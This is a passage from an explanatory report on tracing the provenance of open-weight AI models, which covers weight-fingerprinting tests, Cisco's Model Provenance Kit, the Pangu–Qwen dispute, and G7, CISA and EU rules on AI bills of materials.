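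In their model, pairs of strangers meet at random over many rounds. Both do well if they cooperate, but each can gain by cheating the other. Everyone can see the past behaviour of every account. If people can't change accounts, cooperation is easy to sustain, because anyone who cheats will be punished in the next round. But if new accounts are free, a cheater can return under a new one, and nobody can tell them from a genuine newcomer.

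The solution is to treat every newcomer worse than an established member until they have "paid their dues". Starting again then costs more than a cheat gains. Honest newcomers pay too, although they have done nothing wrong. If a fraction α of the members leaves and is replaced each round, the average benefit from cooperation falls from 1 to

1 − α / (2 − α)

When members stay for ten rounds on average, α is 0.1 and the loss is about 5%. When they stay for four rounds, the loss is about 14%. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large group where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement can do substantially better when accounts are free to replace.

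If new accounts on a model hub had to earn trust, users would avoid their models until the accounts had built up a record. That would be hard on a student who publishes one good model. It may not deter attackers much either, since they can use older accounts, as the people behind the fake game-cheat pages did. Repackaging weakens the system further. 10a Labs found that only 24% of the accounts that remove safeguards also repackage models, so users often download a model from a well-known account that didn't make it. They then rely on the repackager's good reputation instead of the modifier's.

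Charging for accounts would make it more expensive to discard a bad reputation. But as Friedman and Resnick point out, a fee high enough to deter wealthy cheats will also keep out poorer honest people. A well-funded attacker could easily afford a fee that put off most hobbyists.

They propose instead to give each person a single pseudonym that they can't replace, within one community. It would work roughly like this:

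1. The modifier creates a new key pair and disguises the public key mathematically.
2. They send the disguised key to an intermediary, along with proof of their real identity.
3. The intermediary checks that this person has not applied before and signs the disguised key.
4. The modifier removes the disguise. The intermediary's signature is still valid on the key underneath.

The intermediary knows that the person has a pseudonym but not which one, if the person waits a while before using it. If the modifier signed their models with this key and published something harmful, users could reject all their later work, and the modifier could not get a second key. Moore (2018) makes a similar distinction about online debate, where pseudonyms allow limited accountability if they are stable but not if people can change them at will.

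Under this scheme, the modifier could also open an ordinary account. The scheme works only if users are suspicious of ordinary accounts, so it has the same problem as the argument about silence. A permanent pseudonym would link Q to whatever else its modifier had signed, but not to F or B.

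## Can a model's ancestry be recovered from its weights?

The modifier who made Q could leave F and B out of Q's records, but had to publish Q's weights. A program can compare those weights with another model's and often detect whether the two are related.

### Why a derivative resembles its base

A developer who trains a model from scratch first fills it with random numbers, then adjusts them over the whole of training. A developer who fine-tunes starts from finished weights and usually changes each one only a little. One way to see the difference is to write each model's weights as a long list, w and w′, and compute their cosine similarity:

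cos(w, w′) = (w · w′) / (‖w‖ ‖w′‖)

The cosine similarity between two models' weights is 1 if the weights are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. If fine-tuning adds a change one-tenth the size of the original weights, in an unrelated direction, the similarity is still 0.995. Two unrelated lists of a million random weights would typically score within about 0.001 of zero.

Traces can survive much longer training too. To explain this, Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, start from the fact that many different arrangements of weights produce exactly the same outputs. A model's random starting weights determine which arrangement it has. Nothing in training pushes the model toward another, because switching would not reduce its errors. A derivative therefore inherits its base's arrangement, while a separately trained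 model has its own, even if it learned from the same data. The argument is exact only under idealised conditions, which the common training method AdamW doesn't quite meet, but Zhang and Goldstein found it held up well in practice.

A pattern of this kind is called a model fingerprint when someone uses it to infer lineage. It is present without anyone adding it, unlike a watermark, which the developer deliberately adds before release.

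### Cisco's Model Provenance Kit

In April 2026 the networking company Cisco released the Model Provenance Kit, a free tool that compares two models or looks for one model's relatives in a database. It begins with the configuration files, which takes milliseconds. If the architecture doesn't settle the matter, the tool loads the weights and calculates five measures:

| Measure | What it compares |
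|---|---|
| Embedding anchor similarity | How the lists of numbers that represent different tokens relate to one another |
| Embedding norm distribution | How long those lists are, in the geometric sense, which partly reflects how often each token appeared in training |
| Norm layer fingerprint | The small layers that keep values in a steady range, which fine-tuning barely changes |
| Layer energy profile | The overall size of the weights in each layer, from the first layer to the last |
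| Weight-value cosine | A sample of the weights themselves, layer by layer |

The tool combines these into a score from 0 to 1. It also compares the models' tokenizers but leaves the result out of the score, since many unrelated models use the same tokenizer.

Cisco tested the kit on 55 related pairs of models and 56 unrelated ones, with a threshold of 0.70. Help Net Security reports an accuracy of 96.4%. Precision, the share of reported matches that were real, was 98.1%, and recall, the share of real relationships that the tool found, was 94.6%. These figures imply three missed relationships and one false match. The kit recognised every ordinary fine-tuned or quantized model in the test, including those that a different organisation had published under a new name.

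Cisco attributes all four errors to extreme changes, such as shrinking a 12-layer model to 4 layers or rebuilding a model's vocabulary. Such changes could explain the misses but not a false match, because neither model in an unrelated pair is an altered version of the other.

The accuracy may also be lower on new models. According to the documentation for Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit*, the developers used a 111-pair benchmark to decide how much each measure should count, apparently the same benchmark they used to measure accuracy.

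The architecture check is a bigger worry. If two architectures match closely enough, the tool reports a "Confirmed Match" and bases its score on the architecture alone, according to its documentation. But unrelated developers often use the same design, and Cisco's own definition of provenance excludes shared architecture as evidence, as eSecurity Planet's *Cisco Introduces Model Provenance Kit to Strengthen AI Supply Chain Security* notes. The kit did correctly separate Llama 2 from OpenLLaMA, an independent model with a similar architecture, so the check doesn't treat every similar architecture as a match. Still, anyone who plans to accuse a publisher should look at the five weight measures, which the tool lists separately.

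The database holds fingerprints for about 150 base models. If B is one of them, a search could connect Q with B. It wouldn't find F, because F is one company's fine-tuned model and not a well-known base.

### Could the resemblance be chance?

A reader can't judge a score of 0.8 without knowing how often unrelated models score that high. Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) calculate this directly in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. Their null hypothesis, the assumption being tested, is that the two models started from independent random weights. The p-value is the probability of a resemblance at least as strong as the one observed if that assumption is true.

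Nobody can afford to train thousands of unrelated models for comparison, so Zhu and colleagues simulate them. Each layer of a model contains thousands of units, and their order is an accident of the random start. The test shuffles the units of one model to make copies that behave identically and that training could just as easily have produced. A model with no connection to the original should resemble the shuffled copies about as closely as it resembles the original. A derivative should resemble the original much more, since fine-tuning leaves each unit in its place. If k of the T copies match at least as well as the original, then, ignoring ties,

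p = (1 + k) / (T + 1)

With 99 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 0.01. A faster version of the test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other and checks whether the two orders agree. With five units, they would agree completely by chance one time in 120. With thousands of units, the probability for related models fell below about 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest number the computer could store at full precision.

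Zhu and colleagues tested 21 models with the same Llama architecture for shared ancestry. The test identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was related to Meta's Llama 2.

Two independently trained models would be most likely to be mistaken for relatives if they shared the same training data. To check for this error, the researchers trained two models that differed only in their random starting weights and the order of their data. The test did not link them at any of four points in training.

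The exact p-values are valid only if the two models share an architecture and nobody has tried to disguise either one. For other cases, Zhu and colleagues offer a more robust test. It doesn't guarantee exact p-values, but on 141 unrelated pairs its results were distributed much as real p-values would be. The test can also trace individual parts of a model, and it identified the layers of Llama 3.1 8B that Meta probably used to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

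Neither version can distinguish a parent from a sibling. That would be a nuisance if the company discovered a fault in F and wanted to find F's descendants, because every model fine-tuned from B would also test as related to F. They all descend from the same random initialization.

### Comparing answers instead of weights

For a model like Composer 2, whose weights are unpublished, outsiders need another method. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, designed a test that needs only the model's answers:

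1. The tester gives the same short, random prompts to the suspect model, its possible parent and a set of unrelated "control" models, and records the first token that each produces.
2. The tester calculates μ, the share of prompts on which the suspect and the possible parent agree, and μᵢ, the share on which the suspect and control model i agree.
3. For each control, the tester tries to reject the null hypothesis that μ ≤ μᵢ.
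4. The tester reports a match only after rejecting all of these hypotheses, with stricter thresholds to allow for the number of tests.

Suppose the suspect agrees with B on 60% of prompts and with the closest control on 50%. With 100 prompts, the gap could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.08). With 3,000 prompts, the gap is nearly eight standard errors, which rules out chance for practical purposes.

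On two collections totaling more than 600 models, the test had a precision of 90–95% and a recall of 80–90% using 3,000 prompts. More prompts improved recall but reduced precision, because the test began to pick up weaker similarities with other causes, such as shared training data. When the tester already suspected a specific parent, precision was close to 100%.

Precision depends heavily on the choice of controls. With only four randomly chosen controls, it fell to 55% in one collection and below 10% in the other, which contained many specialised models. Two medical models may agree often because both specialise in medicine, and a tester who compares them only with general models will mistake this for a sign that they are related. The largest models in the study had 4 billion parameters, so its error rates may not hold for systems the size of Composer 2.

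Similar behaviour is weaker evidence of shared ancestry than similar weights are. Zhu and colleagues found that Code Llama, which Meta made from Llama 2, differed more from Llama 2 in its predictions than some unrelated models did. *AttnDiff* (2026) changes one word in a prompt to create a contradiction and measures how the model's attention shifts between words. These shifts cluster by model family, but measuring them requires access to the model's internal calculations.

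### Reconstructing a family tree

Even a perfect test of relatedness would not show which of two models came from the other. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024), in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery*, tried to recover both the links between models and the direction of each link.

One program measures the distance between every pair of models' weights. Large distances separate unrelated families, and within a family the closest models are probably parent and child. In a test family of 21 models, this distance correlated at 0.99 with the number of steps between models on the true family tree. For models fine-tuned with adapters, the program uses a different measure, based on the simple mathematical form of an adapter's changes.

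Distance is the same in both directions, so the program needs another clue to tell parent from child. It uses kurtosis, which measures how much a set of numbers is dominated by extreme values:

kurtosis = average of (w − m)⁴ / [average of (w − m)²]²

where m is the mean of the weights. Four weights of −1, 1, −1 and 1 have a kurtosis of 1. Nine weights made up of −3, seven zeros and 3 have a kurtosis of 4.5. Horwitz and colleagues observed that kurtosis rises almost steadily during general training on large datasets and falls during fine-tuning for a narrow task. If F is a fine-tuned version of B, then B should have the higher kurtosis. The final step is an algorithm that chooses the tree with the shortest total distance, adding a penalty for each link that points the wrong way.

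The rule reverses for general training, so using the program requires knowing which kind of training each model went through. This is easy to guess for a famous base model or an obvious fine-tune, but harder for an anonymous upload such as Q.

Horwitz and colleagues tested the program mostly on image classifiers they had fine-tuned themselves. It placed and directed 94% of the links correctly for fully fine-tuned models, 96–100% for models made with adapters, and about 90% for families that mixed the two. They also tested it on five published versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, whose history is well documented, and it got three of the four links right.

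Scaling up would be difficult. Checking every pair of the roughly 3.3 million public models on Hugging Face would take more than 5 trillion comparisons, and *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* reported over 100,000 new uploads a month in 2025. A hub could avoid most of this work by comparing each upload only with well-known base models, but it would miss intermediate models such as F.

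### What survives further changes

Ordinary modifications leave plenty of evidence, and some drastic ones do too:

| Change to the model | Result |
|---|---|
| Further training on 750 billion tokens, over a third of the original amount | Zhu and colleagues' test still detected the relationship |
| One layer's main block of weights retrained from scratch | The sturdier version of that test detected the relationship for each of the 32 layers |
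| 90% of the weights removed | Horwitz and colleagues' accuracy fell by 4% |
| 99% of the weights removed | Accuracy was 68%, compared with about 5% for guessing |
| Half the models in a family quantized | Accuracy fell by less than 1% |

Quantizing Q therefore probably did little to hide its origins. The merge is a bigger problem for family trees, which allow each model only one parent. In a preliminary experiment, Horwitz and colleagues identified both parents of a merged model, but they left a full method to future work. Cisco's test set included models with merged adapters, though the company gives no separate success rate for them.

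Distillation, in which a developer trains a new model to imitate an existing one, can defeat these tests. The tests may still detect the link if the new model starts with some of the old one's weights. Zhu and colleagues' more robust test, for example, linked DistilGPT2, a distilled version of GPT-2, to the original. But if the new model starts from its own random weights and learns only from the old model's answers, Zhu and colleagues define the two as independent. Comparing weights then can't help enforce a licence that covers models made this way.

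Deliberate disguise is the least understood case. Zhu and colleagues found changes that defeated an earlier weight-based test without altering the model's outputs, though their own sturdier test still detected the relationship. Zhang and Goldstein acknowledge that some combinations of changes might escape their method. Nikolić and colleagues assumed that the modifier didn't know about the test, and left the case of one who did for later work. They argue that hiding a model's parent by heavy retraining would cost nearly as much as training from scratch. That is reassuring for tests based on a model's answers, but less so for tests based on its weights, which can be changed without altering the outputs.

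None of these studies gives a detection rate for models altered by a skilled person who knows the test and is determined to beat it. High detection rates on public models mainly show that few people have tried to hide a model's ancestry, or at least that few of their models were included in the benchmarks.

### Marks planted on purpose

A developer could instead plant a watermark in a model before releasing it. The best-known kind marks the text a model generates. The software that picks each word uses a secret key to slightly favour some words, and anyone with the key can later detect the pattern. Zhu and colleagues point out that this doesn't work for open-weight models, because the people who download them choose the software that picks the words.

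The developer can get around this by training the model itself to produce watermarked text. Zhu and colleagues cite 2024 research by Gu and others, which found that models can learn to do this but that the watermark does not survive further fine-tuning. This is a serious weakness because people often fine-tune open-weight models.

A developer can also mark a model by training it to give a secret response to a secret string that nobody would type by accident. Another model that gives the same response probably descends from it. The unpublished bamboo-slip data that exposed Llama3-V worked much like this, although nobody had planned it as a mark. Nikolić and colleagues say that planted marks in general have limited robustness to ordinary modifications, and that adding them may make the model slightly worse.

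Yoon, Chun and colleagues (2025) note in *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* that attackers have imitated text watermarks well enough to frame an innocent provider. Natural fingerprints also work on models already public, whereas a developer can't add a watermark to copies people have already downloaded.

### The dispute over Pangu and Qwen

In the summer of 2025 Huawei released Pangu Pro MoE, a language model that it presented as its own work. Yoon and colleagues, who published as the "Honest AGI Community", claimed in a paper that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by upcycling, which means expanding a smaller model into a larger one and continuing the training.

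Each layer of a model has four large blocks of weights that control attention. For each block, the researchers calculated the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the weights are, and plotted it from the first layer to the last. They then measured the correlation between different models' curves. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B had an average correlation of 0.927, while most pairs among the twelve models compared were between 0.3 and 0.7.

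They supported this with other comparisons. Alibaba had openly upcycled one model from an earlier Qwen model, and the curves of the two stayed close. Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B also looked alike in a set of weights outside the attention blocks.

Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, which developed Pangu, rejected the accusation within days. It said its team had developed and trained the model independently on Huawei's own Ascend chips, without building on another company's model, and had followed the licences of the open-source code it used.

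The correlation is striking, and the method has worked well elsewhere. In Zhang and Goldstein's comparison, it found 99.2% of related pairs while wrongly flagging 1% of unrelated ones. But it reduces each block of millions of weights to a single number, so each curve has only a few dozen points. Two curves can be highly correlated just because both rise. For example, the sequences 1, 2, 3, 4 and 1, 3, 4, 6 have a correlation of 0.99.

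The paper's statistics don't resolve this. Its p-values come from ordinary correlation tests, which normally test whether a correlation differs from zero. Unrelated models evidently have correlations well above zero, so it matters more how often they reach 0.927. Twelve models make only 66 pairs, too few to establish that, and some pairs within the Qwen family reached about 0.9.

The paper therefore gives good grounds for suspicion, but neither it nor Huawei's denial is proof. A signed record of the training, or even checkpoints from its first few days, could have largely settled the argument, because a model trained from scratch starts with random weights, while an upcycled one starts with weights from an existing model.

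### One per cent of a hundred thousand

Investigators had a particular reason to compare Pangu with Qwen, but a hub that screened every upload would mostly compare unrelated models, so even a low error rate would produce many false accusations.

Suppose a hub makes 100,000 comparisons, and 100 of them involve models that really are related. A test with a false-positive rate of 1% will wrongly flag 999 of the other 99,900. Zhang and Goldstein measured how many related pairs several methods find at that rate, which gives these results:

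| Method | Related pairs found, out of 100 | False matches | Share of flagged pairs that are related |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weakest method they tested | 37 | 999 | 4% |
| Yoon and colleagues' method | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| Zhang and Goldstein's own method | 100 | 999 | 9% |

Even the method that finds every related pair is wrong about ten of every eleven pairs it flags. Finding more of the related pairs barely reduces the errors, because nearly all errors are unrelated pairs flagged as related.

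The hub needs a much lower false-positive rate. At one in a million, it could expect about 0.1 false matches in the whole exercise. Zhu and colleagues' exact test can support a threshold that low if its assumptions hold, because its p-values are derived mathematically. A score like Cisco's can't support that threshold because its error rate has to come from testing, and one false match among 56 unrelated pairs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from nearly zero to almost 10%. Cisco's documentation describes the kit's results as strong evidence but "not absolute proof".

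A hub could also use a test that needs little compute to produce a shortlist and a stricter one to check it. The 1% test is a sensible choice for the first step, as long as nobody treats the shortlist as a list of offenders.

### A parent without a person

Suppose the tests work perfectly on Q. The company can search the hub for descendants of F and find Q, even though the modifier never mentioned F. It can then warn the people who downloaded Q, if the hub will pass on the message. An investigator can compare Q with F and B to see whether a fault was already there or appeared later. A CycloneDX record for Q could also list the missing ancestors.

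The investigator still doesn't know who made Q. Anyone who merged the same public files with the same value of α and the same rounding would get the same weights, so the weights can't be used to identify who ran the merge. The search turns up only the names of the laboratory, the company and whoever published the other model in the merge, none of whom made Q.

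## What have governments asked for?

Governments have mostly responded to gaps in software and AI records by publishing voluntary lists of what a good record should contain. A few kinds of product, such as connected medical devices, have binding rules, but these apply to the companies that sell the product, not to the outside developers whose models it may contain.

### The G7 list

The most detailed of these lists for AI comes from the cybersecurity agencies of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. In June 2025 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group's *A shared G7 Vision on Software Bill of Materials for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) set out the idea of an "SBOM for AI", the G7's term for an AIBOM. Experts from the agencies then worked from August 2025 to February 2026 on what such a record should include, with Italy and Germany leading. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group published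 the result, *Software Bill of Materials for AI – Minimum Elements*, on 12 May 2026. It sorts 50 elements into seven clusters:

| Cluster | Elements | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata | 10 | The record itself, including its author, date and signature |
| System-level properties | 9 | The whole AI system, including its components and how data move between them |
| Models | 13 | Each model in the system |
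| Datasets | 10 | The data behind each model |
| Infrastructure | 2 | The software and hardware needed to run the system |
| Security properties | 4 | Protective measures, certificates and sources of information on known flaws |
| Key performance indicators | 2 | Measures of security and of day-to-day operation |

These elements supplement those in an ordinary SBOM, because an AI system is also software. The document calls them "not mandatory" and adds that they create no requirements, standards or legislation. ANSSI, which co-published the document, was therefore speaking loosely when it called them "minimum requirements".

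### How the list would treat F

If the company writes a record for F that follows the G7 list, the record would name its author and carry that author's digital signature. The list has no element for a signature on the model itself, but a signed record that contains the hash of F's weights would protect the weights indirectly.

The list separates the record's author from the model's producer, as CycloneDX does. It also allows several producers, such as the companies that did the original training and the fine-tuning. F's record could therefore name both the laboratory and the company, though a plain list of names wouldn't show which did what. Q's producer entry could be an account name, because the list doesn't require anyone to verify who the producer is.

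The G7 places lineage inside "model description", an open-ended element that also covers a model's capabilities, limitations and software dependencies. The company could write one paragraph there that mentions B, the support tickets and F's trouble with billing questions. A person could follow it easily, but a program searching thousands of records for descendants of B would have to guess the parent from the prose, as it would with a model card.

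Authors might also record lineage in an element called "SBOM dependency relationship", which can state that one component is largely derived from another. Its definition refers to software components and mentions modified copies of program code, so it isn't clear whether authors should use it for weights. If some developers use the description and others use the relationship, searching only one of them will miss part of a model's family. SPDX and CycloneDX both have structured fields for a model's ancestors, which would avoid this problem, but the G7 list includes no instruction to use them.

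The G7's examples of lineage include models used for distillation. This helps because comparing weights often can't reveal distillation, so a written record may be the best evidence of it. The examples also include a model's known derivatives. The laboratory could list F there, but not Q, because it doesn't know Q exists.

An author without access to a model's files may mark its hash as "unknown". This is reasonable for a firm that uses somebody else's model over the internet and never receives the weights. It should rarely be necessary for an open-weight model, since anyone can download and hash the files. Even the person who modified Q could easily supply a correct hash, which would identify Q's files without revealing anything about where they came from.

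For training, the list includes the methods the developer used, such as supervised learning or reinforcement learning from human feedback (training a model on people's judgements of its answers). The example answer is a link to documentation, such as a model card. An AIBOM that follows this example adds nothing to what is already in the model card, so readers learn nothing about the training methods if the card is blank.

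The list is more demanding about datasets. The provenance entry covers where the data came from, how people collected, cleaned and labelled them, who created the dataset, and how they produced any synthetic data. Separate elements cover the dataset's hash, licence and sensitivity, including whether it contains personal information or copyrighted work. The company could fill in all of these for its support tickets without publishing any messages.

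Some of the wording needs revising. For example, the "dataset dependency relationship" is a list of the software used to create and maintain a dataset, but according to its description, it should also show when one dataset derives largely from another, so two careful people could put entirely different things in it.

The G7 agencies warn that an SBOM for AI "by itself is not sufficient" to improve supply-chain security. They want organisations to connect it to vulnerability scanners, security advisories and similar tools. The Log4j inquiry supports this advice, since it found no organisation that had used its SBOMs to locate the flawed library.

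### Is it really a minimum?

People who work on AIBOMs mostly welcomed the list. In CyberScoop's *Major world economies spell out key elements of AI ‘ingredients list’*, Dmitry Raidman of Cybeats estimates that it covers 80 to 90% of what is needed, although he thinks it deals poorly with what happens while a system is running. Daniel Bardenstein of Manifest Cyber worries about how easily organisations could put it into practice. Both have built AIBOM generators, so they know the practical problems, but they also stand to gain if more customers ask for records.

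Allan Friedman, who led work on SBOMs at the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) from 2021 to 2025, was more critical. He told CyberScoop that the document lists types of data that could be useful, but "These aren't the minimum elements." Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Cyber Agencies Issue New SBOMs for AI Guidance* reports that he liked much of the document but considered many of the clusters "hard to measure or even hard to define" consistently across organisations.

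*Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a June paper from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, compares the G7 document with the minimum elements for ordinary SBOMs published in 2021 by the NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency. The NTIA described its elements as necessary and as a baseline. Friedman and Leiserson doubt that the G7 list can serve as a baseline, because the G7 calls its elements optional.

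This criticism is only partly convincing, because the NTIA's list didn't oblige anyone to produce an SBOM either. That list became influential because policies and contracts could refer to it, and they could refer to the G7 list too.

The objection about definitions is stronger. A buyer can easily check whether a record contains a hash, but not whether it adequately describes a system's "security controls", which the G7 describes as ranging from encryption to administrative measures. Two suppliers could both claim to follow the list and produce records with almost nothing in common, and the buyer would have no good way to say that either was wrong.

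Friedman and Leiserson suggest starting with a shorter list. For a model, the list consists of a name, version, identifiers, a hash or equivalent, a licence, a supplier, an origin, a lineage and links to documentation. The supplier is whoever the user got the model from, and the origin is whoever first created it. Friedman and Leiserson warn that merging and extensive retraining can make lineage hard to document precisely.

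They are more cautious about training data, and put a dataset's original sources, lineage, country of origin and processing history in a group that needs further work. Many of the largest developers treat this information as a trade secret, so it will often be missing for the most widely used models. Friedman and Leiserson would keep the entries anyway and have whoever writes the bill of materials record each gap as a "known unknown".

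They also want model developers, buyers, researchers and others to settle the final list in an open process, as happened with SBOMs. Friedman helped lead the SBOM process, so it is unsurprising that he prefers this approach. But broad participation would address a weakness of the G7 list, which government experts wrote without much evidence of what suppliers could provide.

### The revised list for all software

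On 29 July 2026 CISA's *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026) replaced the NTIA's list. CISA wrote it with 17 other agencies, and together they represent 14 countries. The number of data fields rose from seven to 17, and several of the changes matter for models:

| Subject | 2021 list | 2026 list |
|---|---|---|
| Who made a component | A "supplier", which could be taken to mean a distributor | A "producer", with only one organisation for each component |
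| How much to include | Top-level components | All components, including the components of components |
| Missing information | Recorded as a known unknown | The author says whether the information is unknown or withheld |
| Hash of each component | Not an element | An element |
| Signature of the record's author | Not an element | An element |

CISA says the new list applies to AI software, but the list adds no AI-specific elements. CISA refers readers to the G7 document and mentions that model cards and data cards may contain useful information.

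Several agencies put their names to both documents, but the documents differ on how many producers a record can name. The G7 would let F's record name both the laboratory and the company, while CISA allows only one. A record that followed both would need a separate entry for the G7's longer list of producers.

The difference over dependencies has larger consequences. Under CISA's definition, one component depends on another if it needs the other to operate. An adapter therefore depends on its base model, but F doesn't depend on B, because F has a complete set of weights and can run without B. An SBOM could contain every element on CISA's list and still omit B.

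A footnote advises authors to record code copied from another project as if it were a dependency, because this helps people track vulnerabilities. The footnote discusses only code, but the same reasoning would apply to weights that began as a copy of B's. CISA also lets authors exclude files that aren't code. An author might read that as permission to leave out weights and training data, even though the document counts AI systems among the possible components of software.

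CISA's advice on missing information applies more directly to Q. It says that an author who can't tell who produced an open-source component should record its provenance as unknown. A developer who lists Q this way has followed the guidance. CISA warns that customers may treat a record as incomplete if its author withholds essential data, but it gives no similar warning about data the author doesn't have. This is fair to honest developers, but it also gives less scrupulous ones a reason not to ask where a model came from.

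CERT-In, India's computer emergency response team and one of CISA's co-authors, has gone further by covering AIBOMs in its own 2025 technical guidelines, alongside bills of materials for software and hardware.

### Products that need an SBOM by law

Friedman and Leiserson cite a tracker that listed 88 standards and regulations on software bills of materials in June 2026. Such rules usually apply to a type of product, so they affect a model mainly when a company builds it into a product they already cover.

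The broadest binding example is the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024. Most of its duties apply from 11 December 2027. It covers "products with digital elements", meaning software, hardware that contains software, and components sold separately. Manufacturers must include a machine-readable SBOM in their technical documentation. It has to cover at least the top-level components, but manufacturers don't have to publish it.

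The act's treatment of free and open-source software depends on whether anyone supplies it commercially. Someone who gives away software without trying to make money from it is generally outside the act. Organisations that provide sustained support for open-source software intended for commercial use have lighter duties than manufacturers. A hobbyist who uploads a free model would therefore normally not have to write an SBOM. A folder of weights may not even count as software, because the act defines software in terms of computer code.

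A manufacturer that builds the hobbyist's model into a product, however, remains responsible for the product and must exercise due diligence over components from other people, including free ones. But the minimum SBOM needs only the top level of components. If the developer's application contains Q, the SBOM would list Q but could omit Q's ancestors, even if Q's modifier had published a perfect record of them.

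The EU AI Act has separate documentation duties for providers of some AI systems and general-purpose models, but it doesn't require an AI bill of materials as such.

In the United States, the clearest rule applies to medical devices. Since March 2023, companies seeking approval for a "cyber device" have had to give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) an SBOM covering commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software, according to Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026). The FDA can refuse to accept an application if the SBOM is deficient.

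The US Commerce Department weakened a similar duty in its rule on connected vehicles, which restricts the import and sale of certain vehicle technology linked to China or Russia. It first proposed that carmakers and importers file a bill of materials for software or hardware every year. Companies objected that the information was sensitive. Under the final rule, which took effect in March 2025, they must certify that they have checked their supply chains and keep evidence in case the department asks for it. They can use an SBOM as evidence but don't have to.

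### What the US government asks of its suppliers

Federal purchasing rules have also become less uniform. As Morgan Lewis describes, two memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget had told agencies to obtain attestations from software suppliers and, where appropriate, SBOMs. These attestations were suppliers' own assurances about their security practices, not cryptographic records of how they built their software. In January 2026 the office withdrew both memoranda and let each agency decide what to ask for based on risk, so a supplier may need a detailed record for one agency and none for another. Executive Order 14028, which directed the NTIA to publish its 2021 list, remains in effect.

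Congress has been more active on defence. The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses and guidelines for buying new ones, according to LawAI, a legal think tank. GovCIO Media's *NDAA Ushers in Procurement Reforms to Break Pentagon Stovepipes* reports that the act also requires any AI the Pentagon buys to be "secure by design" and orders the Pentagon to remove "covered AI", meaning technology that poses unacceptable risks, particularly if it comes from a foreign adversary.

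A ban based on a model's origin depends on accurate information about that origin. Q was made by merging F with another model. If that other model were banned, Q would contain a share of its weights under a new name, and a contractor who checked Q's page against the list of banned models would find no match.

*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Bynum, 2026), a proposal for the following year's act, would link defence contracts to an "artificial intelligence functional bill of materials". The Pentagon would have to change its purchasing rules so that it could not sign, renew or extend contracts that the amendment prohibits. The amendment has no force unless Congress adopts it.

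Friedman and Leiserson propose a slower approach because they fear that suppliers will face incompatible demands if governments require AIBOMs before agreeing on their contents. Their draft wording would first require contractors to keep an inventory of the models, datasets and software in each AI system, good enough to show quickly whether a newly discovered problem affects the system. Meanwhile, an official would have 540 days to settle the minimum elements of an AIBOM and another 180 days to make contracts require one, nearly two years in total.

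The contractor would keep the inventory itself, so the government would depend on the contractor's word that it existed and was accurate. Friedman and Leiserson point out that contract law and penalties for false claims would give contractors some reason to be honest. They would also require a contractor to note what it doesn't know, including "models that have been modified by unknown processes or by unknown actors", a description that fits Q.

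### Who has to act

The table shows how these measures would affect a lone modifier who gives a model away:

| Instrument | Date | Binding? | Who is expected to act | Is a lone modifier covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 minimum elements for AI | May 2026 | No | AI developers and deployers | Only by choice |
| CISA and partners' minimum elements | July 2026 | No | Organisations that produce, buy or operate software | Only by choice |
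| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Adopted 2024, most duties from December 2027 | Yes | Manufacturers, with lighter duties for some open-source organisations | Generally not |
| US medical device law | March 2023 | Yes | Companies seeking approval for a device | No |
| US connected vehicle rule | March 2025 | Yes, but an SBOM is optional | Carmakers and importers | No |
| US federal purchasing policy | January 2026 | Each agency decides | Agencies and their suppliers | No |
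| US defence act for 2026 | Fiscal year 2026 | Yes, but no AIBOM duty among the provisions above | The Pentagon and its suppliers | No |
| Bynum's amendment | 2026 | Only if adopted | The Pentagon and its suppliers | No |

The binding rules apply to sales and contracts for practical reasons. A company that wants to sell a medical device has to identify itself to the FDA, which can reject the device, and a defence contractor wants the government's money. In both cases the authorities know whom to contact before anything goes wrong and control something the company wants. The company can also choose its components, so a duty on the company puts some pressure on the people who make them.

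None of this works on people who modify models under a pseudonym, because they sell nothing and have no contract with a buyer. A government could require by law that everyone who uploads a derivative model name its parent. That law would be easier to enforce against students and hobbyists who use their real names than against the pseudonymous uploaders it was most meant for, because a regulator would first have to find out who was behind the account and which country they were in.

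Rules about sales also do little for people who download a model for their own use. Nobody has sold them anything, so no supplier has to give them a record.

A buyer may learn less than it needs to even when its supplier is conscientious. Suppose a manufacturer builds the developer's application into a hospital device and asks which model the application uses. The developer names Q and asks Q's modifier where the model came from, but gets no reply. The manufacturer then accurately lists Q in its SBOM as a component of unknown provenance, as CISA advises.

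Some months later the company announces a dangerous fault in F, which Q has inherited. The hospital searches its SBOMs for F and finds nothing. CISA writes that an SBOM's recipient should be able to conclude from such a search that a newly reported flaw doesn't affect them, but here that conclusion would be wrong. The only warning in the record is the word "unknown" next to Q, and the hospital would have to decide whether to investigate Q every time somebody reported a fault in a model Q might have come from.

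## Who could make a missing record matter?

The hospital could have avoided its problem by refusing to buy anything built on a model of unknown origin. A missing record changes what people do only if somebody refuses the model, warns about it or makes it harder to find. Before Q reached the hospital, that could have happened at the hub, at a company that runs models for others, in a firm's own deployment check or in a contract.

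### Uploading to a hub

Of these, only the hub deals directly with Q's modifier. It could require every uploader to name a base model or declare that they trained from scratch, and hold back the upload if they did neither.

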